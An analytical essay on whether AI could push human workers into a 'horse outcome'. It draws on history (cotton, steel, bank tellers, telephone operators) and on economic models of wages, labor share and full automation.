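Tabarrok also objects that people can use new technology, whereas horses "can't drive a tractor". Farmers still earn a living even though food has become much cheaper, because machines let each of them produce much more. Horses did gain from some inventions, and *Learning (more) from horse employment history* gives the canal as an example, but they could not operate the machines that took over the pulling.

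But being able to drive a tractor did not save most farm jobs. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 tractors were saving at least 3.4 billion hours of work a year. That was the work of about 1.7 million people, equal to 27 percent of the fall in farm employment since 1910. Nearly half of the hours saved by 1944 had been spent looking after horses and mules. The farmers who stayed could produce more, but many others needed work outside farming.

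A tool that can do the job by itself doesn't need a user. Albrecht, who is skeptical of the comparison with horses, concedes that a person working with AI must add enough to justify the wage. If the two produce only slightly more than the AI would alone, the employer has little reason to keep the person.

In a discussion below *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, its author sketches a model of this competition between tools for people and machines that work without them:

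output = A × L^α × K^(1−α) + B × R

The first term is what L workers produce with equipment K, and the second is what fully automated machines R produce. A and B measure how good the two technologies are. Investors put their money wherever it earns more, so as automated machines improve, they spend less on equipment for workers. It follows that wages grow at the rate

(growth of A − (1 − α) × growth of B) / α

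If α is two-thirds, the conventional value, wages fall unless tools for people improve at least a third as fast as automated machines. If the tools improve by 1.5 percent a year and the machines by 10 percent, wages fall by nearly 3 percent a year.

The model assumes that people and automated machines make the same product, so it leaves out any work that only people can do. It also assumes that the machines need no people, but each tractor in the 1920s needed a driver.

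## Whether cheaper products and new tasks create enough work

As long as a machine still needs someone to drive or tend it, making a product cheaper can create jobs as well as eliminate them. The number created depends partly on how much more of the product customers buy and partly on what else they buy with the money they save.

### Three industries that grew and then shrank

American cotton mills added workers for most of the nineteenth century, even though each worker produced far more cloth. Bessen finds that output per worker rose nearly thirtyfold over the century while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so making the cloth took roughly three times as much labor by the end. Steel and car makers also added workers through decades of fast productivity growth.

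Then all three industries began to shrink. Mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. The number in steel fell from over 500,000 to 100,000. Imports took some of those jobs, especially from the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

He thinks the turn came because buyers stopped responding to lower prices. In each industry, his estimate of the price elasticity of demand starts well above 1, high enough for rising productivity to add jobs, and ends close to zero.

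| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

The reason is that people value some uses of a product much more than others. They will pay a lot for a first set of clothes, but may buy curtains only when cloth is cheap. Suppose buyers would take 100 yards of cloth if it were free, and the yards range evenly in value to them from nothing to $10. Suppose also that wages are the only cost, so everything buyers spend on cloth goes to weavers, and that the wage rate does not change.

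- At $9 a yard, buyers want 10 yards and spend $90.
- At $5 a yard, they want 50 yards and spend $250.
- At $1 a yard, they want 90 yards and spend $90.

Employment almost triples as better looms bring the price down from $9 to $5, then falls back to where it started as further improvements bring the price down to $1. Buyers' tastes stay the same throughout.

Many economists had attributed the decline of manufacturing to rising incomes, since richer people spend a smaller share of their budgets on necessities. Bessen objects that this can't explain why demand for cotton cloth soared in the nineteenth century, when incomes were also rising. The booms in demand also began with particular inventions, such as the power loom, which reached American mills in 1814, and Ford's assembly line of 1913.

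His model tracks employment in the three industries closely, but he fitted its demand curves to the same history, so someone in 1900 could not have used it to predict when Americans would have enough cloth. He calls the elasticities "very rough". The model also counts the jobs in an industry but does not track who holds them. Britain's hand-loom weavers lost most of their income while its cotton industry was booming.

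Bessen argues that if demand is elastic enough, faster progress in AI will create jobs faster. That is correct, but faster progress also uses up the elastic demand sooner. The cotton industry took more than a century to go from adding jobs to losing them. If AI cut the cost of legal or accounting work by as much in ten years, job growth in those fields might end before new recruits finished training. Bessen limits his argument to ten or twenty years, because by then markets may be saturated and AI may be able to replace workers completely in many more occupations.

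He expected most automation in that period to be partial, as it had been before. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, he found that only one, elevator operator, had disappeared by 2010 mainly because of automation. But an occupation that lost nine-tenths of its workers would still count as surviving, so this is weak evidence about the number of jobs.

### What happened to bank tellers

For years, bank tellers were a favorite example of workers who kept their jobs after machines took over part of their work. A New York bank opened one of the first American cash machines in 1969, and the country eventually had about 400,000. Acton Institute's *ATMs, bank tellers, and the automation paradox* quotes Bessen's explanation that cash machines cut the number of tellers an urban branch needed from about 21 to about 13. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more.

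Banks would have needed 62 percent more branches to keep the same number of tellers. The number of tellers held steady and even rose slightly, according to Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015). Official figures in FRED's *Employed full time* show that the number of full-time tellers grew from 274,000 in 2000 to 342,000 in 2007. Cash machines probably don't explain all of the growth, because lawmakers had also loosened the limits on where American banks could open branches.

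The number of tellers has fallen steeply since then. The federal Bureau of Labor Statistics expected it to drop 8 percent, from 520,000 full-time and part-time tellers in 2014 to 480,000 in 2024, according to Metro's *Why bank tellers won’t become extinct any time soon*. In its May 2024 survey, the Bureau found about 339,000, according to Salary by Occupation's *Tellers Outlook & Requirements*. Even allowing for some difference between the two counts, the fall was about four times as large as forecast. In 2017 the Bureau predicted another drop of about 8 percent by 2026, and Bankrate (2019) found that it had happened within a year. The Bureau now expects a further fall of 13 percent between 2025 and 2035.

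Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that job postings for tellers have fallen by almost two-thirds since 2010, and attributes the decline to digital banking and mobile apps. Cash machines did one of the teller's tasks but left customers with other reasons to visit the branch, many of which phones later removed. In 2016, 84 percent of account holders had spoken to a teller in person during the past year and only 38 percent had used mobile banking, so it was easy to think that tellers' jobs were safe.

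The usual account of cash machines and tellers is right about the period it covers, but it doesn't show that the job was secure. Cash machines helped tellers by making branches cheaper, but tellers lost out when another machine made branches less necessary, much as horses gained work from railways and later lost it to trucks. Pay for the remaining tellers has not collapsed. Their median pay rose 32 percent, from $32,620 in May 2020 to $43,030 in May 2025, somewhat faster than inflation.

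### What happened to telephone operators

Tellers left banking gradually, so what became of them is hard to trace. Telephone operators are easier to follow because each city switched to dial telephones at a known time. In 1920 operators connected most calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. About 4 percent of young, white, American-born working women had this job, and AT&T, the dominant telephone company, hired mostly from that group. Mechanical switches then let callers dial local numbers themselves, and by 1940 these switches served 60 percent of the telephones in AT&T's system.

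For *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), Feigenbaum and Gross collected the dates of these changes from company archives and local newspapers. They compared 261 small and medium-sized cities that switched by 1940 with almost 2,600 that did not. They adjusted for city size because larger cities tended to switch earlier, but some of the timing was close to accidental. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not switch until 1939.

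They also studied what happened to individual operators. Researchers usually trace people between censuses by name, which fails for women who changed their names when they married, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that people had built on a genealogy website. They traced about 27,000 operators over ten years and compared most of them with working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighborhood.

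The switch cut the number of young operators in a city by 50 to 80 percent. Women who already had the job often paid for it:

- Ten years later, they were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators than their counterparts in cities that had not switched.
- Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all.
- Those still working were in occupations that typically paid about 5 percent less than they could otherwise have expected.

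These averages include many women who would have left the job anyway, so the loss to those who wanted to stay was larger. In a government survey of 78 displaced operators, 51 had work a year later, 18 of them back at the telephone company. Many had been unemployed in between, and many earned less than before.

Young women who reached working age after the switch did much better. The switch eliminated operator jobs equal to 0.66 percent of their number, but the share who were working barely changed, with an estimated rise of 0.03 percentage points. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of about 0.9, so this estimate alone doesn't rule out that every lost job left one more young woman without work.

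The growth of other jobs is more convincing evidence. Among employed young women, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share working as typists or secretaries rose by 0.5 points and the share in restaurant work by 0.8, together offsetting most of the loss. Secretaries earned about as much as operators, but restaurant workers earned less, and the youngest women were the most likely to end up in restaurant work.

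Cheaper telephone calls did not create these jobs. Telephone companies usually raised their rates after switching to dialing, and Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that dialing saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for young women whom the telephone company no longer hired. "Medical stenographer", for example, became a job title in this era.

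This is some of the best evidence that new tasks can replace lost ones, but the conditions were favorable. As many as 40 percent of operators quit each year, so cities could adjust mainly by hiring fewer beginners. Offices across the country wanted clerical workers. In the cities that the Depression hit hardest, employment of young women fell after the changeover. Feigenbaum and Gross found no clear drop in wages, but their data could not rule out a change of 10 percent in either direction. The new switches could connect calls but could not type letters or wait tables. A machine that could also do those jobs would have left the next generation of young women with far fewer jobs to move into.

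### How much work is new

*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) counted new job titles in eight decades of Census Bureau records. It is the source of the popular figure that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 were in kinds of work that did not exist in 1940. Among professionals the share was about 74 percent.

People often overstate what new job titles show. The chart *60% of today’s workers are employed in occupations that didn’t exist* (2024), from the investment firm Apollo, describes the new titles as whole occupations. Many are specialties within old occupations, and some describe work that existed long before the title was listed. SciTechDaily explains that the Census Bureau adds a title once enough people do the work. "Tattooers" entered the list in 1950, though tattooing is thousands of years old.

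The starting date also matters a great deal. In newer research, Autor and colleagues find that 18 percent of American workers in 2011–2023 held jobs introduced since 1970. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, but the second is more relevant to someone who has just lost a job because it covers a period close to one person's working life. For new work to make up for the jobs lost to AI, either AI must displace people slowly or new work must appear much faster than it has before.

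New work has also moved away from the middle of the pay scale. A draft by Autor, Salomons and Seegmiller (2021), also titled *New Frontiers*, finds that before 1980 most new work was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since then it has mostly been in highly paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. A displaced clerk would therefore often need a degree or have to accept lower pay. The 60 percent figure is a count of new jobs, not a measure of whether people who lost old ones moved into them.

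### Whether spending will still reach people

People can also keep working in old kinds of jobs if customers spend more on them. Nursing is not new, but it employs more people when patients can afford more of it. Albrecht therefore adds up the human work in everything people buy, whether the job is old or new. The labor share of the economy is

S = Σ (share of spending on a product × share of its price that pays for human work)

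The second share is the product's embodied labor. Albrecht defines the horse outcome as S falling to zero.

He thinks that is very unlikely, because people have tended to spend past savings on products that take a lot of human work. In 1929 American consumers spent most of their money on physical goods, and now they spend about two-thirds of it on services, where a larger share of revenue goes to workers. He cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that attributes over 75 percent of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes rather than changing prices. If that is right, people want more services as they get richer, rather than simply buying more of whatever machines make cheap.

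Albrecht also notes that workers receive 67 percent of the value added in industries that buy a lot of software, compared with 55 percent in industries that buy little. This is weaker evidence, because industries with many office workers need software for them to use. He also cites the Bureau of Labor Statistics' forecast that the number of software developers will grow by 17.9 percent from 2024 to 2034, but the Bureau's record of forecasting teller jobs is a reason not to rely on this forecast.

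To show how extreme a collapse would have to be, he supposes that AI takes over 85 percent of the economy, including law, medicine and most management. The other 15 percent of spending goes to things like elder care, live performance and skilled trades, in which human work makes up at least 30 percent of the price. The labor share is then at least

0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045, or 4.5 percent

Albrecht calls this the "lowest possible bound", but it depends on two numbers he chose. If people spent 5 percent of their money on such things and human work made up 10 percent of the price, the bound would be 0.5 percent. His list also mixes two kinds of work. Customers hire a roofer because they want a roof, and most would presumably accept a robot that built one as well for less. But they go to a concert partly to see a person perform, and only that kind of demand would remain if a machine could do everything.

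The economist Alex Imas expects people to buy more "relational" goods, which they value partly because of the person who supplies them, as AI makes other things cheap. Albrecht describes experiments in which people would pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that others could not buy it. Exclusivity added 44 percent to the value of art made by a person, compared with 21 percent for art made by AI. The experiments suggest that people regard human work as scarcer, which helps explain why they might pay extra for it. They don't measure how much of a household's budget would go to such goods once machines offered good alternatives.

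### Why human services might lose their share

About six weeks before Albrecht's essay, the economist Philip Trammell had argued that the labor share will probably approach zero in the long run. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he begins with the best case against his own view. Let K be the amount of machine-made goods that each person has and L the amount of human services, and suppose their satisfaction is

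10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

Machine-made goods can give people up to ten times as much satisfaction as human services can. But each additional unit of these goods adds less satisfaction than the one before, and prices depend on how much one more unit is worth. As people get close to having all the machine-made goods they want, nearly all their spending therefore goes to human services. If L stays at 1, human services take 9 percent of spending when K is 1, 52 percent when K is 5, and 99 percent when K is 10.

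In this example, machines only make more of the same goods, but real companies also invent new ones. Trammell compares human services to original Coca-Cola, which only its maker can produce. Its share of American soda sales fell from over half in 1940 to less than a fifth today because other companies kept inventing drinks that some people liked better. People have likewise found new things to buy, such as cars and phones, though an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that they would run out of uses for horses, cheese and tents and spend everything on songs.

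Human services would also have to compete for money with other things:

- Land, minerals and natural beaches would stay scarce too. Mining alone makes up 1.2 percent of the American economy, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation make up less than 0.6 percent.
- Armies, companies and litigants might keep spending more on machines to beat their rivals.
- Rich people might put their money into investments instead of services. If machines could build other machines, that spending would pay for no human work at all.

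Time is another obstacle. A concert takes up an evening, and as machine-made entertainment improves, people may prefer to spend the evening with that entertainment instead, even if the concert is free.

Trammell's examples are analogies, and some analogies support the opposite conclusion. He acknowledges, for instance, that people would still rather watch human chess players than much stronger computers. But he also has evidence from the whole economy. A 2023 study by Hubmer found that richer Americans spend a larger share of their budgets on products that take a lot of human work, as Albrecht's argument requires. The American labor share still fell, even before AI could do most jobs, because new technology kept making capital more useful, and this outweighed the shift in spending.

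### What a floor of 4.5 percent would mean

Albrecht argues that the labor share will not reach zero, while Trammell thinks a share stuck below 5 percent would leave an economy almost as unequal as one with no labor share at all. Both claims could be true, because Albrecht's floor of 4.5 percent is above zero but below 5 percent.

Falling to zero is also too strict a definition of what happened to horses. Americans kept millions of them for recreation, so spending on horses stayed well above zero, but that did not save the work of the millions that had once pulled plows and wagons.

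Wages could fall even if the labor share has a floor, because they also depend on the size of the economy. If the labor share fell from 60 percent to 4.5 percent and total income stayed the same, workers would receive 7.5 percent of what they earn now. Total income would have to grow about thirteenfold to restore their current earnings, which would take about 88 years at 3 percent annual growth or 27 years at 10 percent. Trammell takes no position on whether wages would rise or fall. In the simplest models they rise, because people keep a comparative advantage in some tasks and gain from trade, but he thinks they could also fall to zero.

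The floor also doesn't determine how many people would have jobs. In an economy of unchanged size, 4.5 percent of income could employ everyone at 7.5 percent of today's pay, or 7.5 percent of today's workers at full pay. It could also go mostly to a few famous performers. Much depends on which human services people with money want to buy, since spending on elder care would reach far more workers than spending on concerts by stars. How well everyone else could live on their share would depend on prices, and machines that make food and clothing cheaper might not lower the price of land.

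## Whether pay can fall below the cost of living

If wages fall while land stays expensive, people could have work and still not earn enough to live on. Mokyr and colleagues expect comparative advantage to leave most workers with useful tasks, but it doesn't guarantee that those tasks will pay enough to cover the cost of living. Horses still had a comparative advantage in some tasks after engines arrived, but for most of them the work was worth less than the cost of their upkeep.

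### Comparative advantage and the horse's upkeep

Suppose a horse can plow 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (such as one ton for five miles). A tractor can plow 5 acres a day or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both jobs, but it gives up 10 ton-miles of hauling for each acre it plows, while the horse gives up only 5. The horse therefore has the comparative advantage in plowing.

A farmer who owns one of each has 3 acres to plow every day and sells any hauling that is left over.

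| Use of the horse | Hauling left to sell |
|---|---|
| Horse rests, tractor plows 3 acres | 20 ton-miles |
| Horse hauls, tractor plows 3 acres | 25 ton-miles |
| Horse plows 1 acre, tractor plows 2 | 30 ton-miles |

Using the horse to plow frees the tractor to haul 10 more ton-miles a day. The horse is worth keeping only if that extra hauling sells for more than the horse's upkeep. Suppose, with invented prices, that the horse costs 40 cents a day to keep. If hauling sells for 6 cents a ton-mile, the horse adds 60 cents a day and the farmer gains 20 cents by keeping it. At 3 cents a ton-mile, it adds only 30 cents and the farmer loses 10. The horse has the same comparative advantage at every price, but below 4 cents a ton-mile the farmer is better off without it.

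Better tractors push the price toward that threshold. If a new model can plow 10 acres or haul 100 ton-miles a day for the same daily cost as the old one, each acre a horse plows still frees a tractor to haul 10 ton-miles. But competition would roughly halve the price of hauling, and with it the value of the horse's work.

Ricardo used comparative advantage to explain why a country that is worse at making everything can still gain from trade. If the terms are bad, the country can go back to producing for itself. Horses replaced by engines could not fall back on feeding themselves, because they owned no pasture.

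### Why cheaper feed was not enough

Tractors also made horses cheaper to keep, which might have kept them in work. A farm horse ate the crops from about three acres a year. Olmstead and Rhode report that feeding American horses and mules took 93 million acres of cropland in 1915, 65 million in 1930 and only 5 million in 1960. Those on farms also grazed about 80 million acres of pasture around 1910, and farmers later used most of it for cattle. The freed land made crops cheaper, and the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930.

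Farmers had a reason to give up horses because the whole cost of keeping one did not fall as fast as the value of its work. Besides feed, horses needed stables, vets and a great deal of the farmer's time. Olmstead and Rhode's figures imply that around 1920 American farmers spent about 1.55 billion hours a year looking after horses, or roughly 60 hours for each of some 26 million animals. Cheap hay did not reduce those hours, and rising farm wages made them more expensive. Between 1944 and 1960, the time farmers spent on horse care fell by 683 million hours a year, while time spent maintaining tractors and related equipment rose by only about 100 million.

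Cheap feed thus delayed the displacement of horses but did not prevent it. AI would probably make many things cheaper for people too, so a fall in money wages would make them poorer only if wages fell faster than the price of what they need.

### When average wages must rise

The horse example covers one farm and takes prices as given. Economists have also modeled whole economies, in which wages, prices and the number of machines all adjust.

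Digitopoly's *an old result on automation and wages* (2019) describes a simple model from a 1965 book by Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both economics and AI. The economy makes one good, which people can either consume or use as capital, and labor is the only input in fixed supply. Competition keeps the price of the good, set at 1, equal to its cost:

wage × labor per unit + (1 + interest rate) × capital per unit = 1

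Suppose making one unit of a good takes half a day of labor and uses up half a unit of capital, and the interest rate is 10 percent. The daily wage is then 0.90 units. A new method needs only a tenth of a day of labor but uses up 0.7 units of capital. If the interest rate stays at 10 percent, the wage rises to 2.30 units, even though each unit takes 80 percent less labor. Workers get the whole gain because employers can get more capital at the same interest rate but can't get more workers.

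The new method also needs 40 percent more capital per unit, and the demand for capital could raise the interest rate. If the rate rose above 30 percent, workers would earn less than they did before the invention. At 33 percent, the wage would be 0.67, and the old method would again be as cheap as the new one. Simon recognized this exception.

In *Robot Arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2017) reach a similar result for an economy with many goods and many kinds of workers. They assume that doubling all inputs doubles output, that firms compete hard and that the interest rate is constant. Under these assumptions, better technology must raise the average real wage unless machines and other investment goods become more expensive relative to consumer goods. In practice, investment goods have become relatively cheaper. Cheaper new machines reduce what the owners of existing machines can earn, which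 leaves more of the gain for workers.

This result is about the average, and Caselli and Manning accept that most workers could lose and that employers might not want some kinds of workers at any wage. Everyone would gain if people could move freely between occupations, but the hand-loom weavers could not do so. Caselli and Manning also point out that wages could fall if firms gained market power, if the interest rate rose, or if robots needed a scarce input such as a rare earth. The economist Ben Moll commented below the Digitopoly post that he and two colleagues had overturned the result by assuming that capital becomes more expensive as firms demand more of it.

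### When machines can do every task

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) study what happens as work approaches full automation. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. People can do every task, but machines can do only those below a limit that rises exponentially. Below the limit, one unit of capital does the work of one person.

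If there is no limit to how difficult tasks can be, there are always some that only people can do. Wages then depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to the building of machines. Automation pushes workers into fewer tasks, which lowers their pay, but a larger stock of machines makes the remaining human work more valuable. With Korinek and Suh's illustrative numbers, wages keep growing as long as machines take over less than 18 percent of the remaining tasks each year. If automation is faster than that, wages collapse even though some tasks still require people.

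If human abilities have an upper limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse, however much people save and invest. In a scenario where full automation takes 20 years, wages rise a little at first, then collapse before machines can do every task. In a five-year scenario, they collapse after about three years.

By my calculation from their parameters, wages end at a little over a third of their starting level, while the yearly return on capital, after wear and tear, rises from about 6 percent to 40 percent. This is the exception Simon recognized. Machines that can do all work, including building more machines, remain profitable however many there are, so saving does not bring the return back down. Korinek and Suh's result is compatible with Caselli and Manning's, which assumes a constant interest rate, because full automation violates that assumption.

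*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that computers can do all work, given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. It separates bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. Energy production might be bottleneck work and live performance supplementary. AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work, because the limited number of people would otherwise hold back growth. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human.

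Comparative advantage does not prevent pay from falling below the cost of living. Restrepo explains that when a very large country trades with a small one, the large country may make both goods and set their prices. In his model, AI is the large country, and people earn at most the value of the computing power that their work saves. Similarly, a horse that plowed a field was worth the hauling that the tractor could do instead. Once wages reach this limit, they stop rising while output keeps growing with computing power, so labor's share of income falls toward zero.

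The limit could be high at first. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers could perform about 10^21, the equivalent of only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. But the estimate of total computing power dates from early 2023, and computers do not need to imitate a brain to do its work. Korinek and Suh note that adding two numbers takes a computer one operation and may take a brain the equivalent of billions.

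Restrepo also proves that total wages cannot fall below their level before AGI. A group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so in a competitive market their work must be worth at least that much outside the zone.

The two models are close, even though this result sounds like the opposite of a wage collapse. Restrepo starts from an economy with no computing power, in which people produce everything by their own labor. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages after full automation equal what people would earn if no task were automated, which is exactly Restrepo's minimum. Workers today earn more than that because they have machines to work with. Both models therefore allow wages to fall far below their present level, and neither includes a cost of living, so they don't show whether people could survive on those wages.

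### When AI is made with labor

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, drop the assumption that AI is a kind of capital. In their model people make AI, which then competes with some workers and not with others. They distinguish three groups:

- Substitutable workers, such as routine coders and translators, do tasks that AI can do equally well. They can also help to make AI.
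- Complementary workers, such as software architects, help to make AI and also work in other industries.
- The remaining workers, such as nurses, do neither.

As AI improves, it gets cheaper. Workers it can replace have to match its price, so their pay falls. Workers who complement AI gain in two ways, because other industries use AI alongside them and have to compete with AI companies to hire them. The third group's pay rises in line with the economy.

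The table shows my calculations from one of Jackson and Kanik's examples, in which the groups are equally large and start with equal pay. It covers the period from the first use of AI until AI has replaced all substitutable workers outside the AI industry.

| Group | Change in pay |
|---|---|
| Substitutable workers | −45 percent |
| Complementary workers | +65 percent |
| Other workers | +10 percent |

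Output also rises by 10 percent. After this point all the substitutable workers are making AI, and their pay begins to rise again. But AI would have to become six times as productive as it was at the low point before these workers earned as much as they did at the start. If they could not help make AI, their pay would keep falling toward zero and eventually drop below any cost of living, even in a growing economy.

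During the transition, retraining moves a worker from the substitutable group to the better-paid complementary group, but it does not narrow the pay gap for those who do not retrain. The gap depends on how productive AI is, not on how many people are in each group.

Workers as a whole do well in this model largely because of two assumptions Jackson and Kanik make. The first is that making AI takes only labor, with no chips, energy or land, so under competition all income goes to workers. The second is that AI can never do the work of complementary workers. If AI could do most of the work of building AI, it could substitute for these workers too, and the outcome would look more like the one Restrepo describes.

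### Scarce computing power and scarce land

The models differ mainly in which input remains scarce. In Simon's model, only labor is scarce, so workers receive the gains. In Jackson and Kanik's, the scarce input is the labor of people whom AI cannot replace. In Restrepo's, it is computing power, and its owners end up with nearly all the income.

A shortage of computing power protects wages only until companies have built enough computers. Korinek and Suh find that when AI suddenly becomes able to do many new tasks, wages may fall gradually as companies add the computers needed to run it. Once machines have fully taken over those tasks, further investment in computers can raise wages again, provided some tasks still need people.

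Nobody can build more land or minerals, and this kind of scarcity is much worse for workers. Korinek and Suh add to their model a fixed supply of minerals that receives 10 percent of all income. They still assume an endless supply of human tasks and automate only 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, a pace at which wages would otherwise rise forever. With the minerals included, wages peak after about ten years. The minerals limit how many machines are worth building, so even very slow automation eventually lowers wages.

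In the long run, workers in this version earn only the yearly cost of owning a machine that could replace them. Korinek and Suh assume that interest and wear come to 14 percent of the machine's price a year. At a hypothetical price of $20,000, the worker would earn $2,800 a year. Employers choose between worker and machine based on what the machine costs them, and nothing in the model ties that cost to the worker's cost of living.

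Restrepo acknowledges that land also weakens his minimum, because people in a zone without AI would need somewhere to live and grow food. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a family working an acre by hand can grow $2,000 of food a year, while a power company would pay $5,000 a year to cover the acre with solar panels. The family could not afford to stay if it rented the land. If it owned the acre, it could lease it out and be better off, but it would be living on rent, not wages.

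Restrepo thinks the danger is limited because AI would also help people expand the supply of energy and usable land. He adds that wages and rents together would still rise. This is reassuring for society as a whole but not for people who own no land, since they would collect no rent. Their pay could fall while their living costs rose, which did not happen to horses because hay became cheaper as tractors spread.

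Korinek and Suh find that if AI also speeds up invention by automating research, rising productivity can lift wages again after they have collapsed. They think scarce resources would probably limit this growth eventually, but they do not model automated research and scarce resources together.

### Ownership, votes and the supply of workers

Brynjolfsson and McAfee pointed out that people, unlike horses, can own capital. Owning land, shares or computing power protects people's income but does little for their wages. People with other income can refuse badly paid work, but an employer who can use a machine instead need not offer them more. Since most people own little, Restrepo suggests paying everyone a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the income from it.

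Simon thought the main difference between horses and people was that the number of horses depended on the demand for them, whereas people do not exist because employers need them. Olmstead and Rhode found that in six important breeding states, the number of registered stallions and male donkeys typically fell by more than two-thirds in the decade to the mid-1920s. Having fewer horses helped to support the price of those that were left. The human population would not shrink in this way if employers needed fewer workers, so wages would not get the same support and people's incomes could fall.

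Voters can press a government to protect wages by slowing automation. Korinek and Suh consider such a policy in their 20-year scenario, starting in year 14. Wages then keep growing instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually gives up almost all of the output it could have had.

Taxes and transfers protect income and can cost much less. In Jackson and Kanik's model, taxing the wages of complementary workers to support substitutable workers does not reduce output, but only because everyone in the model works the same amount whatever the tax. To keep substitutable workers as well off as before, the tax rate must rise at first but can fall later, because complementary workers' pay keeps growing. The rate must rise throughout the transition to keep substitutable workers' share of total income constant.

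A government that wanted to compensate the workers who lose out would have to tax different people depending on which model is right. In Caselli and Manning's model, total wages rise, so taxing the workers who gain would be enough. If the labor share falls toward zero, as Restrepo expects, most of the money would have to come from the owners of computing power. Caselli and Manning warn that redistribution is especially difficult when the winners and losers live in different countries.

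## Which features predicted the outcome in past cases

Economic models show what machines could do to workers under given assumptions. *Technology and Labor Markets* (Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) instead examines what new technology has usually done, by comparing American patents since the 1830s with the tasks people did at work.

### What two centuries of patents show

The US government had no detailed list of job tasks before 1939, so Liu and colleagues had a language model search the web and list the tasks of every census occupation in each decade from 1850 to 2010, about fourteen per occupation. They then measured how similar each task was in meaning to each patent, and counted the closest 5 percent of pairs as exposure. Patents for automatic telephone exchanges matched the work of telephone operators, and a patent for a window-glass machine matched the work of glassworkers.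 Glassblowers' wages fell by 40 percent as such machines spread.

An occupation's technology exposure is the average for its tasks. Liu and colleagues also measured concentration, which is high when a few tasks account for most of the exposure. Their basic equation is

employment growth = β × average exposure + γ × concentration + controls

Occupations with average exposure one standard deviation higher had 11 to 13 percentage points less employment growth over ten years. A difference of that size would move a typical occupation past about a third of the others. Among occupations with the same average exposure, those whose exposure was one standard deviation more concentrated in a few tasks had 6 to 7 points more growth, which offsets about half of the loss. Liu and colleagues think this is because workers can spend more time on their other tasks when a machine takes over only a few.

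From 1910 onward, jobs also grew faster in industries where the number of patents grew faster. When an industry's patent growth was one standard deviation higher, its employment grew 8 to 10 points more over a decade. This fits the idea of a scale effect, but many of those patents had nothing to do with automation. Some telephone patents, for example, extended the reach of long-distance calls. More jobs also didn't guarantee workers a bigger share of the gains. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues found in *Technology-Skill Complementarity and Labor Displacement* (2019) that better technology in an industry went with higher output per worker but a lower labor share.

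Older workers lost the most. Liu and colleagues followed age groups within each occupation over ten years. For each additional standard deviation of exposure, employment grew about 11 points less among people who were 46 to 65 at the start, 7 points less among those who were 26 to 45, and 2 points less among the youngest, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Many older workers probably stopped working altogether, as some displaced telephone operators did. If they had mainly moved to other occupations, younger workers should have moved even more, because they have less experience to give up.

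The effect of exposure also depended on the kind of task. Exposure of manual tasks was associated with job losses throughout the period after 1910. Exposure of cognitive tasks was associated with job gains between 1910 and 1970 but with losses between 1960 and 2020, probably because calculating machines had helped office workers while computers could replace some of them. A forecaster in 1960 who had studied the previous fifty years would have expected the next office machines to create office jobs. Exposure also shifted toward cognitive tasks, whose share of all matches between patents and tasks rose from about 8 percent in 1850 to 36 percent in 2010, according to NBER's *Technological Advance and Labor Demand* (2026).

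### How far to trust the pattern

Inventors may aim at jobs that are already changing, for example because workers are scarce. To allow for this, Liu and colleagues predicted the patents in each field from earlier breakthroughs in other fields and used only the predicted part. The results hardly changed, which makes it more likely that technology caused the job losses.

But exposure was a weak predictor of growth in any single occupation. In the simplest version of the equation, average exposure and concentration together account for only about 2 percent of the differences between occupations in ten-year growth. Between 1880 and 1920 they had almost no measurable effect. Liu and colleagues suggest that the machines of that era may have complemented workers more, that immigration and new markets were changing employment at the same time, and that the census recorded occupations less consistently.

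The economist William Kerr, who commented on the study, points out that a coal miner's job may depend less on mining machines than on solar panels and batteries, which match none of the miner's tasks. Mobile banking also hurt tellers indirectly. Kerr also worries that the language model's descriptions of nineteenth-century jobs may reflect today's knowledge.

Another commentator, Christina Patterson, questions why concentration helped. The study gives all of an occupation's tasks equal weight. When she asked a language model about telephone operators in the 1920s, it listed twelve tasks, including plugging in cords, watching lights and ringing subscribers. Most of these were parts of one task, connecting calls. An exchange that eliminated this core task would therefore seem to affect many tasks, while exposure to a machine that did one minor task would seem highly concentrated. Occupations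 with concentrated exposure may have done better because the machine left their main task alone.

Lawrence Schmidt, who co-wrote the study, replied that important tasks tend to appear more often in the lists and so get more weight. This helps justify the measure of average exposure, but it doesn't show that workers shifted from one task to another. If Patterson is right, workers whose main task a machine can do can't count on their other tasks to keep them employed. Kerr adds that once machines do everything in a warehouse except one task, the owner has a strong incentive to automate that task too, because the building would then no longer have to suit people.

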